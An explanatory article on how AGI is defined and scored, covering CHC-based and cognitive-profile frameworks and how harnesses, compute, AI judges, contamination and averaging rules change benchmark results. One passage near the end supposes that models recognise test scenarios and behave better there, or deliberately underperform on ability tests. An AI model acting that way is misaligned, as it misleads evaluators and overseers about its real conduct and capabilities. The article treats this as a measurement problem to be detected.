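| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images and videos | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
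| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from vision and hearing. GPT-4 scored zero in both because the version in the comparison could not process images or sound. Another seven points came from on-the-spot reasoning and six from mathematics.

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, a co-author of the framework, and Laura Hiscott describe GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI. But the framework's pass marks make that distance hard to interpret. To earn the four points for avoiding hallucinations, a model must invent answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a benchmark of very specific factual questions. GPT-5 did so on more than 30%. Reducing that rate to 6% would leave its AGI score unchanged, while reducing it to 4% would add all four points.

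Visual reasoning has the same problem. GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, compared with a human average of 88.9%. The pass mark is 80%, so GPT-5 received no credit for visual reasoning, the same as GPT-4, which could not process images. A percentage point of the overall score therefore represents different amounts of improvement in different parts of the test.

The total is also not fully reproducible. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and examples rather than an automatic test, and they accept that different graders may give different scores. They acknowledge that weighting the domains equally is only one reasonable choice, and they recommend publishing the ten domain scores alongside the total.

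### The zero for long-term memory

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage because of how the test separates it from working memory. An evaluator shows the model something new, such as a limerick, a phone number or a 3,000-word story. After the equivalent of 48 hours of other experiences, the evaluator opens a new session and asks about that material. Other tasks check whether the model still follows a user's preferences a week later. The evaluator turns off external tools for all of these tasks.

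A language model of this kind does not change after training. It can use earlier text within a session, but a new session starts without that text. Every task in this domain requires information to last from one session to another, so recall within a session earns no credit, and a model without lasting memory cannot score above 90% in total.

Developers can work around the limitation by giving a model a very long text to refer to or letting it search a database of past conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use one ability to make up for a missing one. In their view, long texts take a lot of computation to process and cannot hold weeks of experience, and searching a database is no substitute for learning from experience.

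Burnell and colleagues prefer instead to test a whole system, including its built-in tools, and to measure how well it keeps track of information without prescribing how it does so. An assistant that saves notes and consults them the next day could receive credit under their approach but would presumably get zero under the other. The difference may not matter to a user who only wants the assistant to remember a delivery address. It matters more if the assistant has to learn a job over several months, because the assistant may need to change how it works as well as store facts.

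In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so there was no published total for GPT-6 Astra to compare with the claims OpenAI and Nvidia made about it. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps they saw in 2025, but thought lasting memory would need a breakthrough. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

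### A profile instead of a total

Burnell and colleagues object that earlier efforts do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Their own list draws on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients as well as psychological tests. It has eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, meaning the production of outputs such as text, speech and actions
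- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches

Problem solving and social cognition complete the list, and each of these combines several of the basic faculties.

The list differs from the one based on CHC theory. Mathematics is a separate domain in the CHC-based list, while Burnell and colleagues treat knowledge of such subjects as part of memory. Only their list includes metacognition as a separate faculty. They recommend measuring speed but do not count it as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Both teams started from research on human cognition but arrived at different sets of ten, so an average over one set would not mean the same as an average over the other.

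The protocol has three stages. First, evaluators give the system a broad set of tasks that isolate each faculty. The questions should stay private so that developers can't train models on them, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in difficulty and format, because a system may do well on multiple-choice questions for reasons that have little to do with the faculty being tested.

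Next, the evaluators give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education. For each faculty, the evaluators then calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. The system's cognitive profile consists of these ten percentages and an estimate of the uncertainty in each. Burnell and colleagues illustrate the idea with three hypothetical profiles and do not yet report one for a real system.

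One of these hypothetical systems is above the human median in all ten faculties. Most people would not meet this standard, although it sounds like average human ability. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them, since (1/2)^10 = 1/1,024. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share is larger. With normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, it would be 1/11, or about 9%. A system could therefore be below the median in one faculty and still have a more even profile than most people.

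Suitable tests do not yet exist for many of the faculties on the list. In March 2026, Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle opened a competition to design them, with $200,000 in prizes. It covered the five faculties where Burnell and colleagues saw the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

One prizewinner in the executive functions track was Turn Bench, a set of simple games. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, describes how he or she created it with a partner. In the farm games, a player can gather resources every turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes halfway through, so a good player may have to abandon the original plan. In one game, a Claude Haiku model had spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time.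 It wrote that this had been a critical mistake and that it must finish what it had started, then kept building.

The battle games require the player to discover which creatures are effective against which opponents, and in some versions these match-ups change partway through. A Qwen model found an ideal match-up on its third turn but spent about ten turns rechecking the alternatives, and the rules changed before it committed to its choice.

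All five people who tried the games found them quite trivial. That suggests a real difference between people and these models, but it is far from the representative baseline in the protocol. Even if only 55% of adults could win a particular game, five randomly chosen adults would all win it about 5% of the time.

Another entry, *Prajna-Bench* (2026), tested metacognition in seven models with 100 items each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with a score of 0.58, and Gemma-3-27B came last with 0.30. These scores rank the models, but placing the models on the human scale the protocol requires would take testing a representative sample of people on the same items.

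### Whether a test measures the same thing in a machine

The most serious objection to both frameworks, which better samples would not answer, is that psychologists calibrate a test on a particular population, and its scores may not mean the same thing outside that population. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) liken giving language models human tests to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor might display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean the robot was dead.

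The technical condition for such a comparison is measurement invariance. It requires that

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where F is the distribution of test scores X, y is a level of the ability ξ, and g is a group. In words, test-takers with the same ability must have the same chance of getting any given score, whichever group they belong to.

Suppose people with ability ξ score 50 + 10ξ on a test on average, where ξ is the number of standard deviations above the human mean. Language models with ability ξ score 70 + 2ξ on average. A model that scores 70 would appear to be two standard deviations above the average person, although its ability is only average. A model two standard deviations more able would score 74, so judged by the human scale, the two models would appear to differ by only 0.4 standard deviations.

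Researchers can check for this by estimating α and λ separately for people and models and testing whether the values differ. The clearest failures so far involve personality questionnaires. In an earlier experiment, summarised in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), three language models took such a questionnaire. They tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not show the five-factor structure that psychologists find in people. The answers could still pass a common check of whether a test's items are consistent with each other. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in 17 models tested for sexism, racism and moral attitudes. The models' scores did not match their behaviour in practical tasks, and in some cases the correlation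 was negative.

These results do not transfer directly to tests of ability, because a model can distort its personality score by agreeing with everything but cannot solve a logic puzzle that way. However, reasoning tests show signs of a similar problem. Raven's Progressive Matrices ask the test-taker to choose the shape that completes a pattern. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models score 15 to 40 points higher when they receive a written description of the pattern instead of the picture. Enlarging ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic also caused a large drop in models' performance, though people would hardly notice the difference. The picture version seems to be largely a test of vision for the models, while for people with good eyesight it is mainly a test of reasoning.

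Hendrycks and colleagues address this problem by using both versions of the puzzles and giving each half of the points for induction. They also concede that on-the-spot reasoning, which strongly predicts people's performance on other cognitive tests, need not do so for AI systems. They therefore give reasoning the same weight as every other domain and treat the puzzles as a direct measure of abstract reasoning rather than a proxy for overall intelligence.

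Burnell and colleagues reply that their framework is about what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. They expect that some human faculties will prove irrelevant to machines and that machines will have abilities with no human counterpart. Some AI systems, for example, already perceive their surroundings with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. They therefore present their list as a starting point for later research to revise.

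The two camps are closer than the title of the critics' paper, *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, might suggest. Olawale Salaudeen co-wrote both that paper and *A Definition of AGI*. In the critics' paper, Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing people and models on the same test can reveal something about models' abilities, but they object to treating a high score as evidence that a model has the same underlying trait as a person.

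The replies hold if a score only records which tasks a system can do. A system that solves 90% of a set of private planning problems can solve planning problems of that type, even if its method is nothing like a human's. But human ability tests are useful mainly because a short test can predict performance on many other tasks. zxsimon points out that decades of research link test results to professional success in people, while little comparable evidence exists for language models. Burnell and colleagues agree that researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to real-world performance.

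Collecting that evidence is harder for models than for people, because it is unclear what a representative sample of models would be. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a few originals. If scores on different tests correlate in such a sample, that may be only because larger models with more training data do better at everything.

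Researchers studying models have the advantage that they can rerun a test on exactly the same model after changing the order of the answers, or give several models identical extra training before testing them. Sühr and colleagues propose using such experiments to build new tests around the ways models actually differ.

### Which humans set the human level

Even on a test that worked identically for people and machines, "human level" would depend on which people took it. Suppose scores are normally distributed with the same spread in every group, and a system scores half a standard deviation above the average for all adults. It outperforms 69% of them. If people with more schooling average half a standard deviation above all adults, the same system outperforms only 50% of that group. If specialists average another full standard deviation higher, it outperforms 16% of them.

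Burnell and colleagues chose a broad sample to capture the range of human ability, but they require upper secondary education because many real tasks depend on schooling. DeepMind's earlier levels of AGI compare a system only with adults who already have the relevant skill. The same system could therefore be above the median on one scale and below it on the other, although both scales come from the same company.

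*A Definition of AGI* also uses different reference groups for different tasks, although its stated standard is a well-educated adult. For the fluency tasks, such as listing uses for a pencil, a model must match a typical well-educated adult. For full marks on the matrix puzzles, it must score in the top 10% of a human population. The top mark in an Advanced Placement exam often corresponds to the 80th percentile or better among pupils who chose to take that exam. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every area they test, which is more than having a university degree, so most graduates would presumably score lower.

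Some human baselines combine the successes of several people. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten people attempted each task, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concludes that untrained humans can solve all the tasks. A typical person might solve far fewer. If five people each had an independent 60% chance of solving a task, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.4^5, or about 99%. A model that solved 80% of the tasks would then score well below the group's combined result but well above the average individual.

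Access to tools changes what the comparison measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures its memory. Letting people search too makes the comparison fairer, but it then compares how each finds information. Hendrycks and colleagues turn search off for common-sense questions and allow it for current affairs, where even a well-educated adult might need to check the news.

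Time limits can also favour one side. Many fluency tasks allow 60 seconds, and a language model can write far more than a person in that time. The gap might narrow if both had an hour, because the person could add many more ideas. People can have the advantage on tasks that involve images or computer use, since GPT-5 was slower than people at some of them. Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend measuring response speed across all the faculties. A correct software repair that takes a minute is usually far more useful to a waiting programmer than one that takes six hours.

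## How test conditions change a score

Time limits and tools also affect comparisons between one model and another. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of the public evidence up to August 2026, writes that a benchmark result is "not an intrinsic property of a model". It comes from a model, a test and a procedure together, which Costa expresses as an equation:

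Y_(m,b,v,p,r,j,t) = h_(b,v)(θ_(m,t); p, r, j) + ε

- Y is the observed score.
- m is the model.
- b is the benchmark and v is its version, since a revision may add, remove or correct items.
- p is the protocol, which includes the prompts and the harness (the software around the model during the test).
- r is the computing budget that the model may use while answering.
- j is the judge, meaning the person, program or AI model that marks the answers.
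- t is the date of the test, which matters because a provider can update a model without renaming it.
- θ (the Greek letter theta) is the model's underlying ability, which may have several dimensions.
- h is the function that turns ability into a score on that version of the benchmark.
- ε is the remaining error, including luck.

Costa calls this an accounting identity and does not estimate its terms from data, so it shows what can change a score but not by how much. A single result is also not enough to separate the terms. Even if a score were just the model's ability plus an effect of the protocol, a score of 60 could mean an ability of 50 with a protocol that adds 10, or an ability of 70 with one that subtracts 10.

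### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the same ARC-AGI-3 games with two different harnesses. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other, the Provider Adapter.

These percentages compare the number of actions a model takes on each level with a human baseline, which is the median among the people who completed that level. They are not shares of games solved. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the baseline. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), states that humans can solve all the environments. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

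The harnesses differed in what information Astra kept between moves. Before each move, Astra works through the problem in text that OpenAI keeps hidden. The standard harness carries forward only the notes Astra writes. If it works out that a switch opens a door but doesn't write that down, it may have to work it out again. The adapter preserves the hidden reasoning from one request to the next. It also uses compaction, which replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary.

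ARC Prize ran both versions at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before acting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
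| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline figures differ in effort level as well as in whether the adapter was used. At the same effort level, the gap between standard and adapter scores ranges from 35.9 to 80.5 points, so no fixed correction would convert one into the other. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run, so chance may explain part of the pattern, such as the lower score at low effort than at none.

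ARC Prize treats the two figures as measures of different things. The standard harness shows how models compare when they all use the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory features its provider designed for it. ARC Prize regards the results as meaningful progress but does not call Astra AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

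There is a good case for using the adapter when comparing the model with people, because human players remember their own reasoning between moves. The standard score depends more on how well the model writes notes to itself, a useful skill that the human players didn't need. The finding that Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median human comes from a run with the adapter.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, news coverage widely compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the two scores came from different test conditions. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The Next Web acknowledges that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. The summary table in ARC Prize's *Results* could lead readers to make the same mistake, because its single ARC-AGI-3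 column lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6, which matches the standard run, and 99.95% for GPT-6, which matches the adapter run.

### Computing budget and number of attempts

A model can often improve an answer by working on it for longer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mostly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured this effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks. Tokens are the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes.

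The gains from larger token budgets differed greatly between benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects, raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added an average of 11.9 percentage points. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points, though the sample contained only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, raising it from about 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points. Evaluators already use large budgets on that benchmark, so most of the benefit may come below 16 million tokens.

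A small fixed budget can also understate the difference between old and new models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving relatively early as the budget grew, while later ones generally continued to gain. In a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. A regulator could not use a score from a much smaller budget to determine the most damage a model could do.

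When a test allows several attempts, the score depends on what counts as success. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. Its chance of succeeding all five times is 0.3^5, or about 0.2%. Requiring a success rate of 50% or 80% would give yet another result for the same model.

McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers in one run and counted a task as solved if any answer was correct. This raised scores by between 6.4 points (FrontierMath) and 17.3 points (Humanity's Last Exam) compared with counting only the first submission. In half of the runs, the software reported whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it.

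Few users can provide such feedback, because someone who already knows the answer has little reason to ask. Even without the feedback, the scoring was generous, because a model received credit for a correct answer even if it later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Their main scores are therefore better evidence of what a model can produce than of what a user should expect.

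### Access to tools

Tools can raise a score even more than a larger budget can. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema makes a model write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 95.35% with Schema. Both runs used the same model weights, the numbers learned in training.

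Part of that rise may come from how Zeng and colleagues combined their runs. When a game's score was below 80, they repeated the game at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result. If a model's score on a game is equally likely to fall anywhere between 60 and 90, single runs average 75, but this rule raises the average to about 80. Repetition alone could hardly explain a gain of 82 points, so most of it probably came from the programs and working method that the harness imposed.

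ARC Prize saw similar behaviour when it let Astra run code. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict the patrols. The human testers could not run code, so ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together. A company whose employees will use the model with such tools may find this combined score more useful than a score for the model alone.

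Bean and colleagues note in their review of benchmarks that the creators of GSM8K gave their own model a calculator because they wanted to test reasoning rather than arithmetic. Bean and colleagues recommend making the calculator part of the benchmark, because otherwise a difference between two scores may only reflect which model had one. Alternatively, the model could submit an expression such as 17 × 24 for the scoring software to calculate.

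### Replacing the judge

A program can check a multiple-choice answer but cannot easily decide which of two essays is better, so evaluators increasingly leave such decisions to another AI model. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested the effect of changing the judge while keeping the answers the same. In three of their four datasets, the judge chose the better of two answers, and the researchers compared its choice with a reference verdict.

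No judge was best on every dataset. GLM-5.1 came first on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately difficult pairs, with 90.0% accuracy. MiniMax-M2.7 led on a broader set called PandaLM with 85.7%, and mimo-v2-pro led on a sample of ordinary users' preferences with 74.2%. The benefit of using a larger judge also depended on the dataset. Replacing the smallest Qwen3 model with the largest raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 67.8% but made almost no difference on PandaLM.

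Judges also respond to features unrelated to quality. When Yang and colleagues reversed the order of the two answers, MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar. A bias of this size could decide a close contest. Suppose the judge favours whichever answer comes first in those 14.7% of cases, and prefers model A in 44.0% of cases and model B in 41.3% regardless of order. Model A then wins 58.7% of the comparisons if its answers always come first and only 44.0% if they always come second. Showing each pair in both orders removes this advantage from the average.

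Asking the same judge several times helps much less than asking several independent judges. Three judges who are each right 70% of the time will reach the correct majority verdict 78% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 70% of the time if they always make the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that repeated votes by the smallest Qwen3 model were almost perfectly correlated, and its accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five.

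### Faulty items, contamination and recognised tests

Errors in a benchmark affect some models more than others. OpenAI estimated in an audit that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. At that rate, a model that solves 90% of the sound tasks and passes 20% of the broken ones scores 69% (0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20). A model that solves 80% of the sound tasks but passes 60% of the broken ones scores 74% and ranks higher. Faulty tests could also help explain why extra tokens made so little difference on this benchmark, since more tokens won't help if the test rejects a correct repair.

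Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains test questions or answers. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 20% of the items and can solve 60% of the rest. It will score 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60, or 68%, although it can solve only 60% of new items. Researchers can check for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind. Bean and colleagues report that performance on GSM8K dropped significantly when researchers did this, and they consider the drop a likely sign of contamination.

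Keeping the answers secret solves only part of the problem. If developers repeatedly choose the training methods that raise a particular score, their models become better suited to that benchmark than to similar tasks. This can happen even if developers act in good faith and never train on the test items. *ARC Prize 2025* adds that the reasoning of leading models is still limited by the range of knowledge they have acquired. A model may therefore do well on a new puzzle because it has learned many similar ones.

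ARC Prize tests commercial models on a set of "semi-private" games, requires providers not to retain the data, and compares the results with those on its public games. It considers the public ARC-AGI-3 games harder, so it expects lower scores on them. But with the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. Either exposure to the public games or luck could explain this. ARC Prize's rules for verifying submissions allow differences of up to 15 points on this benchmark.

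A model may also recognise that it is being tested, perhaps because the scenario looks artificial, and behave differently. This matters most in tests of conduct, where a model might follow the rules only when it suspects it is being checked. Suppose a model behaves properly in 95% of the scenarios it recognises as tests and in 80% of all other situations. If it recognises 60% of the test scenarios, it will behave properly in 89% of them overall. A later model with the same two rates that recognises 90% of the test scenarios will score 93.5%. It will look safer, although it still behaves properly in only 80% of situations outside tests.

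On tests of ability, the error could instead make a score too low if a model deliberately underperformed. Costa's equation has no separate term for a model's recognition that it is being tested, so that recognition would have to count as an effect of the protocol on a particular model. Costa does note that repeated measurements of a model's behaviour can change with the order of the items, the persona the model adopts and the earlier conversation. Comparing test results with records of ordinary use is one way to look for such differences.

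### How benchmark designers handle these problems

Bean and colleagues examined whether benchmark creators guard against misleading scores. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and an AI model screened the abstracts and kept 522, from which 29 expert reviewers selected the final 445. The reviewers then answered 21 questions about each article, covering what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its creators' claims.

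The reviewers also found that only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without them, readers cannot tell whether a two-point lead is larger than the variation between repeated runs. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 32.4% of the articles compared models with people.

Other choices can make a benchmark measure something besides its stated subject. Of the benchmarks, 21.1% required answers in a structured format such as JSON, so a model might solve a medical problem but receive no credit because it misplaced a bracket. Bean and colleagues suggest testing formatting skill separately and allowing retries. AI judges contributed to the scores in 17.1% of the benchmarks, which could therefore be affected by the problems that Yang and colleagues found.

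The review's percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who independently assessed the same 46 articles agreed only moderately (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at these conferences, so the percentages describe academic practice better than the private tests that developers run before a release. Still, nearly every article had a weakness in at least one area, and disagreements between reviewers alone are unlikely to explain that.

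### One setup for all models or the best setup for each

A fixed harness is meant to make scores comparable. It gives every model the same instructions, memory and tools, so a developer cannot gain an advantage by spending months on the surrounding software. But the same setup can suit some models better than others. OpenAI made this complaint in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored low on ARC-AGI-3. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, so the test put Sol in conditions it had not been trained for.

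Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI recommends that evaluators use these settings because they match those in its products. The company benefits from higher scores and sells the interface it recommends, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra showed an even larger effect.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* links the complaint to competition with Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 5 had just set a record of 30.2%. The dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, the two companies' models were tested under different conditions, even though the procedure was nominally fixed.

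Choosing the best setup for each model avoids this handicap but can change the ranking. Suppose model A scores 60% and model B scores 40% with a common harness, but A scores 75% and B scores 90% when each uses its best one. A developer with more money can also try more setups, which tends to raise the highest score by chance even if all the setups are equally good. If 20 setups each have an expected score of 60%, and chance variation has a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest result will average about 65.6%. Selecting the setup on one group of items and reporting its score on another removes this bias.

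Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, proposed a compromise in response to OpenAI. He would exclude harnesses built for the benchmark but allow general settings available to every customer. According to The Decoder, he acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but accepts it if settings and costs are clearly reported. ARC Prize has since adopted both kinds of test for ARC-AGI-3, and its policy is to report their results separately.

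Which figure to use depends on the decision. A researcher comparing models needs results obtained under common conditions, and a customer needs results from the configuration they will buy. When the concern is misuse, results from the best available setup matter most, because an attacker will not be limited to the standard one. McFadyen and colleagues recommend plotting performance against computing budget and comparing models over the same range. This shows whether one model leads throughout or only when both have a large budget.

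Even giving two harnesses equal budgets requires choosing a unit, such as tokens or dollars. Astra's adapter harness used 49% fewer tokens than its standard harness on the combinations of game and reasoning effort that both solved. The adapter runs in ARC Prize's table also cost less, at $17,332 to $23,457 each, compared with $26,098 to $49,791 for the standard runs. All of these runs exceeded the $10,000 limit per run in ARC Prize's written policy, so enforcing it would have cut every run short. A token limit would have allowed the two harnesses different amounts of time and money.

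## How averaging scores from different domains changes the ranking

Even when two models take the same tests under the same conditions, their ranking can depend on the aggregation rule, the formula that combines several scores into one. Suppose model A scores 0.90 on coding and 0.50 on four-option question answering, while model B scores 0.65 and 0.70. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, puts A ahead by 0.700 to 0.675. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two scores' product, puts B ahead by 0.675 to 0.671.

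Most benchmarks with several tasks use the arithmetic mean. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) traces this habit to "unspoken utilitarian principles". Utilitarians judge an outcome by total welfare, regardless of how it is distributed among people, and the arithmetic mean likewise ignores how unevenly a model scores across tasks.

### Weights, guessing and units

A leads by 0.25 on coding and B leads by 0.20 on question answering. If coding has weight w and question answering has weight 1 − w, A ranks first when 0.25w > 0.20(1 − w), which means w must exceed 4/9, or about 44%. Equal weights are just above that threshold, so they put A first. Giving question answering 60% of the weight puts B first.

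The question-answering scores also need correcting for blind guessing, which hardly affects coding scores. The corrected score is k = (x − 0.25) / 0.75, where x is the raw score. This lowers A's score from 0.50 to 0.333 and B's from 0.70 to 0.60. The arithmetic means across the two domains become 0.617 for A and 0.625 for B, so B now leads on the arithmetic mean too.

Correcting for guessing widens B's lead on question answering from 0.20 to 0.267. This has the same effect on the ranking as keeping the raw scores and reducing coding's weight to 3/7, just below the 4/9 threshold. The correction's accuracy also depends on how models guess. A model that can rule out one wrong option has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly, and the formula credits it with more answers than it knows.

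Other tests have less compatible units. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an index that includes the two tests described in *independent ai testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. One uses Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess, and rated GPT-5.2 at 1428 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 1399. The other subtracts points for false answers and runs from −100 to 100. Averaging such results requires rescaling them first. Dividing the Elo ratings by 1,000 turns the 29-point gap into 0.029, and dividing by 2,000 halves that, so the divisor acts as another weight on the Elo test.

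### How far a strength can offset a weakness

The arithmetic and geometric means belong to one family, called generalised means:

M_p = ((x_1^p + x_2^p + … + x_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here x_1 to x_n are the scores in n domains, and the exponent p determines how much unevenness lowers the result. With p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and with p = −1 the harmonic mean. The formula is undefined at p = 0 but approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

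| Rule | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 0.700 | 0.675 | A |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0.671 | 0.675 | B |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0.643 | 0.674 | B |
| Lowest score | 0.500 | 0.650 | B |
| Arithmetic mean after correction for guessing | 0.617 | 0.625 | B |

Choosing the exponent p means deciding how far strength in one domain may offset weakness in another. For small changes, each percentage point A loses on question answering requires a gain of (0.90/0.50)^(1−p) points on coding to keep its average unchanged. That is 1 point under the arithmetic mean, 1.8 under the geometric mean and 3.24 under the harmonic mean. A and B tie at p ≈ 0.13, and their test results don't show whether p should be above or below that value.

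### A coherence-based measure of AGI

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids choosing a single exponent by averaging over a range of them:

AGI_AUC = 1/(p_max − p_min) × ∫ AGI_p dp, integrated from p_min to p_max

AGI_p is the generalised mean of a model's domain scores, with exponent p. The AUC, or "area under the curve", is the average height of the curve when AGI_p is plotted against p. Fourati uses values of p from −1 to 1. In the two-model example, A scores 0.671 and B scores 0.675 on this measure.

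A single zero score makes the geometric mean zero and the harmonic mean impossible to calculate directly. Fourati therefore replaces each zero with 10^(−6) and describes this value as a minimal detectable competence.

Fourati applied the measure to the ten domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues based on human ability tests. Fourati used an early version of the scores, which gave GPT-5 five points for working memory and a total of 58%, later corrected to four points and 57%. On the early scores, GPT-5 got 58% at p = 1, 50% at p = 0.5, 16% at p = 0 and almost 0% at p = −0.5. Its average over the whole range of p was 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4. The corrected scores lower GPT-5's average to about 23%.

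Much of GPT-5's drop from 58% to 24% comes from a single zero, for long-term memory storage, and from the small number that replaces it in the formula. The published results correspond to a replacement of one millionth of full marks. With a replacement of 1% of full marks, the same formula gives GPT-5 about 36%. No test of GPT-5 distinguished between those two levels of memory.

The result also depends on how researchers divide abilities into domains. Hendrycks and colleagues score memory storage and memory retrieval separately, and GPT-5 got 0% on storage and 40% on retrieval. Combining the two into one domain with a score of 20% would have raised GPT-5's geometric mean from 16% to 55%.

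Fourati also simulates a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise the same. The arithmetic mean rises three points, to 61%, while the coherence-based score rises from 24% to about 55%. Fourati sees this as a sign that modest improvements in the weakest abilities can greatly improve overall coherence. But any formula that penalizes near-zero scores so heavily will produce a similar jump, so the simulation cannot show that the successor would be twice as capable.

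In an appendix, Fourati applies geometric means within the domains as well, and GPT-5's score for visual processing falls from 40% to about 1%. Fourati concludes that even 24% is an upper bound on the model's general competence. However, one of the zeros that lowered the visual processing score is for visual reasoning, where GPT-5 came fairly close to the pass mark, so the geometric mean counts a near miss as a complete inability.

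### Whether to penalise imbalance

Fourati argues that human abilities depend on each other, as reasoning does on working memory, and that the weakest component often limits a complex system. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly compare the mind to an engine, and warn that a system that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia.

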